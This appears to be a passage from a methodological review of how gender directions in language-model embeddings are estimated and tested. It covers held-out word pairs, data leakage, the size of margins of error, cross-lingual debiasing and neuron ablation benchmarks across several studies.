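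Related words could raise the score on held-out words. Nine of the 31 pairs are *vader*–*moeder* ("father–mother"), *zoon*–*dochter* ("son–daughter") or compounds of these, such as *schoonvader*–*schoonmoeder* ("father-in-law–mother-in-law"). BERT splits many rarer words into pieces, and Klein and colleagues averaged the vectors of the pieces. A classifier trained on *moeder* may therefore be more likely to classify *schoonmoeder* correctly. The published figures don't show which of the two effects is larger.

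The classifier's accuracy rose from about 50% at the start of training to above 92% after 20 passes through the books. Klein and colleagues define this figure as accuracy on the whole dataset and do not state that it is the average over the held-out groups.

Each vector has 768 numbers, and in that many dimensions a flat boundary can separate 62 points under almost any labelling. A classifier tested on its own training words could therefore score well even if the vectors had no gender direction.

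However, the starting value suggests that the figure may come from held-out words. An untrained BERT model already gives different words different vectors, so a classifier tested on its training words would probably score well above 50% from the beginning. To help settle this, the tester could swap the labels "male" and "female" in a random half of the pairs and train the classifier again. If the accuracy stayed near 92%, the classifier would mainly be recognising individual words.

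The large number of vectors also makes the result look more precise than it is. If the 9,968 vectors were independent, the 95% margin of error around 92% would be about half a percentage point. If the classifier gets either all or none of a word's occurrences right, the effective sample size is only 62, the number of words, and the margin is about 7 points. Treating pairs rather than words as the independent units could widen it further.

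Klein and colleagues also trained classifiers on one coordinate at a time. The best of the 768 coordinates reached just over 77% accuracy, which they regard as relatively high. But if every coordinate classified the 62 words at random, the best one would still get about 70% right. A fair test would choose the coordinate using some pairs and measure its accuracy on others.

Klein and colleagues also tested the gender direction on names of professions, which were not among the words used to estimate it. They generated 5,148 sentences such as "The woman is a plumber" and checked whether the profession's vector fell on the side matching the subject's gender. The table gives the results for female subjects.

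| Form of the profession | Mostly female profession | Mostly male profession |
|---|---|---|
| Form with a female ending, such as *verpleegster* | 97% | 83% |
| Neutral form, such as *verpleger* | 60% | 9% |

The direction clearly applies to words outside the training list. Endings that also occur in the list, such as *-in* in *koningin*, can't fully explain this, because many of the professions end in *-ster*, an ending that no female training word has. The 9% means that when a neutral word such as *directeur* ("director") follows "the woman is a", its vector usually stays on the male side.

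### Nouns without partners

Xiao and Li studied grammatical gender, where the problem of separated partners does not arise because inanimate nouns such as the Spanish *luna* ("moon") have no counterpart of the other gender. They used 5,988 Spanish and 5,998 French nouns and split them by noun for cross-validation.

Xiao and Li do not report keeping related nouns in the same set. Many Spanish feminine nouns end in *-ción*, for example, so the training nouns probably reveal the gender of many test nouns. This is hardly a flaw if the aim is to predict grammatical gender, because nouns outside the list have the same endings.

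A second experiment tested whether removing grammatical gender preserves the difference between male and female job titles. It used 100 pairs of titles per language, such as *actor*–*actriz*, that were not used to estimate the direction. This requires a more demanding kind of generalisation, from words for things to words for people. On average, 82% of the difference remained with the best overall method, which subtracts one gender's average vector from the other's.

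The printed equations for this test have the same flaw as those for the nouns, so the program may have used the separate "semantic" gender direction that the text mentions. The article does not list the gendered words that define that direction. Xiao and Li have published their gender pairs online, so readers could check whether any of those pairs are among the 100 test pairs.

### Leaving out one pair at a time

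An earlier study, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023), did separate whole pairs. It examined the output vectors of LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model compares these vectors with its representation of the preceding text to choose the next word. Each word or word piece has the same output vector in every sentence, so these vectors are static even though the model is contextual.

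For each of 27 concepts, including male–female with 11 pairs, they tested every pair as follows:

1. Leave out pair i and average the pair differences of all the others, which gives a direction g.
2. Compute the inner product of g with the left-out difference dᵢ, using ⟨g, dᵢ⟩ = gᵀΣ⁻¹dᵢ. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of all the output vectors, and its inverse gives less weight to directions in which words vary a lot.
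3. Compare the result with those for 100,000 random word pairs.

For 26 concepts, including male–female, the left-out pairs aligned with the direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as *bus*–*seats*. In the simple model used earlier, with s² = 1, including the tested pair among the 11 would have raised its score by about 10%. Leaving it out therefore matters, but is unlikely to have determined the result.

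The leave-one-out score also measures how strongly a direction g, learned from other pairs, would shift the model's choice between the words of a held-out pair. If λ represents the preceding text and γ denotes an output vector, the log odds of *queen* over *king* are λ · (γ(*queen*) − γ(*king*)). Adding αΣ⁻¹g to λ changes these log odds by exactly α⟨g, d⟩, where d is the pair difference.

Park and colleagues ran such an experiment with prompts like "Long live the", and *queen* overtook *king* as the most likely next word. They do not report leaving *king*–*queen* out of the direction for this experiment.

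The method works only with words that the model represents as single tokens, which excludes *princess*. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) adds that concepts such as truthfulness have no suitable word pairs.

Removing the defining words only from the test data is a weaker check, because the direction still comes from the same pairs. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* reports an estimate of −0.194 with a direction based on five pairs. The estimate was still −0.194 after excluding the defining words and other words gendered by definition, but these were only 42 of 2,924 terms, so a large change was unlikely. Using ten pairs instead of five changed the estimate to −0.208.

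### Holding out a language

In *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*, Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025) held out all the data from one language. Their method learns from texts labelled by the author's or subject's gender rather than from defining pairs. It finds the direction most strongly associated with the labels in a group of languages, removes it, and repeats this for other combinations of languages.

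One experiment used English, German and French biographies and three language models. The score is the gap between men and women in how often a classifier correctly predicts their occupation. The table averages the published results over the three models.

| Language tested | Gap before, in percentage points | Reduction when the language was included | Reduction when the language was held out |
|---|---|---|---|
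| English | 14.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| German | 25.9 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| French | 23.6 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Debiasing achieved only about a quarter of the improvement when the tested language was held out. Debiasing with the tested language alone reduced the gap by 2.6 points on average, similar to the version that includes it with other languages, so that version's advantage doesn't come from combining more groups of languages. Bansal and colleagues likewise found in static embeddings that removing one language's gender direction had little effect on another's.

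In a second experiment, which used a multilingual BERT model to detect hate speech, holding out the language gave mixed results for gender. The gap fell from 4.4 to 0.1 points in English and from 12.0 to 6.8 in Portuguese, but it grew in Spanish, Italian and Polish. The Portuguese test set contains only about 200 tweets, so its result is especially uncertain.

These tests measure how well debiasing transfers between languages, which matters for languages with little labelled data, but not how well it would work on new words within a language. Shao and colleagues do not report separating words when the tested language is included in training, so the same first names and gendered job titles can occur in both training and test biographies.

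### Holding out a benchmark

Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, tested a debiasing method on benchmarks not used to build it. The method switches off individual neurons, units inside the model that each produce one number. GKnow is their own collection of prompts about gender, some about facts, such as the pronoun for *sister*, and others about stereotypes, such as the gender of a nurse.

To find the neurons most responsible for stereotyped answers, they raised each neuron's value step by step from 0 to its normal level and measured the effect on the probability of the expected answer. They then set the most influential neurons to 0. The table shows the results of switching off 50 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. They used 104 sentences about gender from StereoSet, an older benchmark of stereotypes.

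| Test | Probability of the expected answer before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| GKnow, stereotypes | 67.7% | 47.0% |
| GKnow, facts | 91.5% | 79.9% |
| StereoSet | 65.3% | 62.6% |

The probability of a stereotyped answer fell by about 21 points on GKnow but by less than 3 on StereoSet, where the change was not statistically significant. Leakage may account for some of the difference. Veloso and Schütze divided GKnow into 6,294 training prompts and 698 test prompts, and they do not report keeping the test words out of the training set. The prompts that ask for a gender use four sentence patterns per word. If 80% of these prompts were randomly assigned to training, 99% of the remaining ones would contain a word that also appears in training.

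But the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks. The chosen neurons affect answers such as "female", whereas most StereoSet answers are other nouns and adjectives. Testing GKnow's sentence patterns with words absent from the training prompts could separate the explanations.

A third benchmark, DiFair, contains sentences whose context determines the gender and sentences whose context leaves it open. The score is the gap between the probabilities of the most likely male and female words. After Veloso and Schütze switched off ten neurons, the gap fell significantly, from 45.6 to 40.3 points, in sentences whose context determined the gender. The fall from 6.5 to 5.8 points in the other sentences was not significant. The clearest effect to carry over to this benchmark was therefore a loss of legitimate information about gender.
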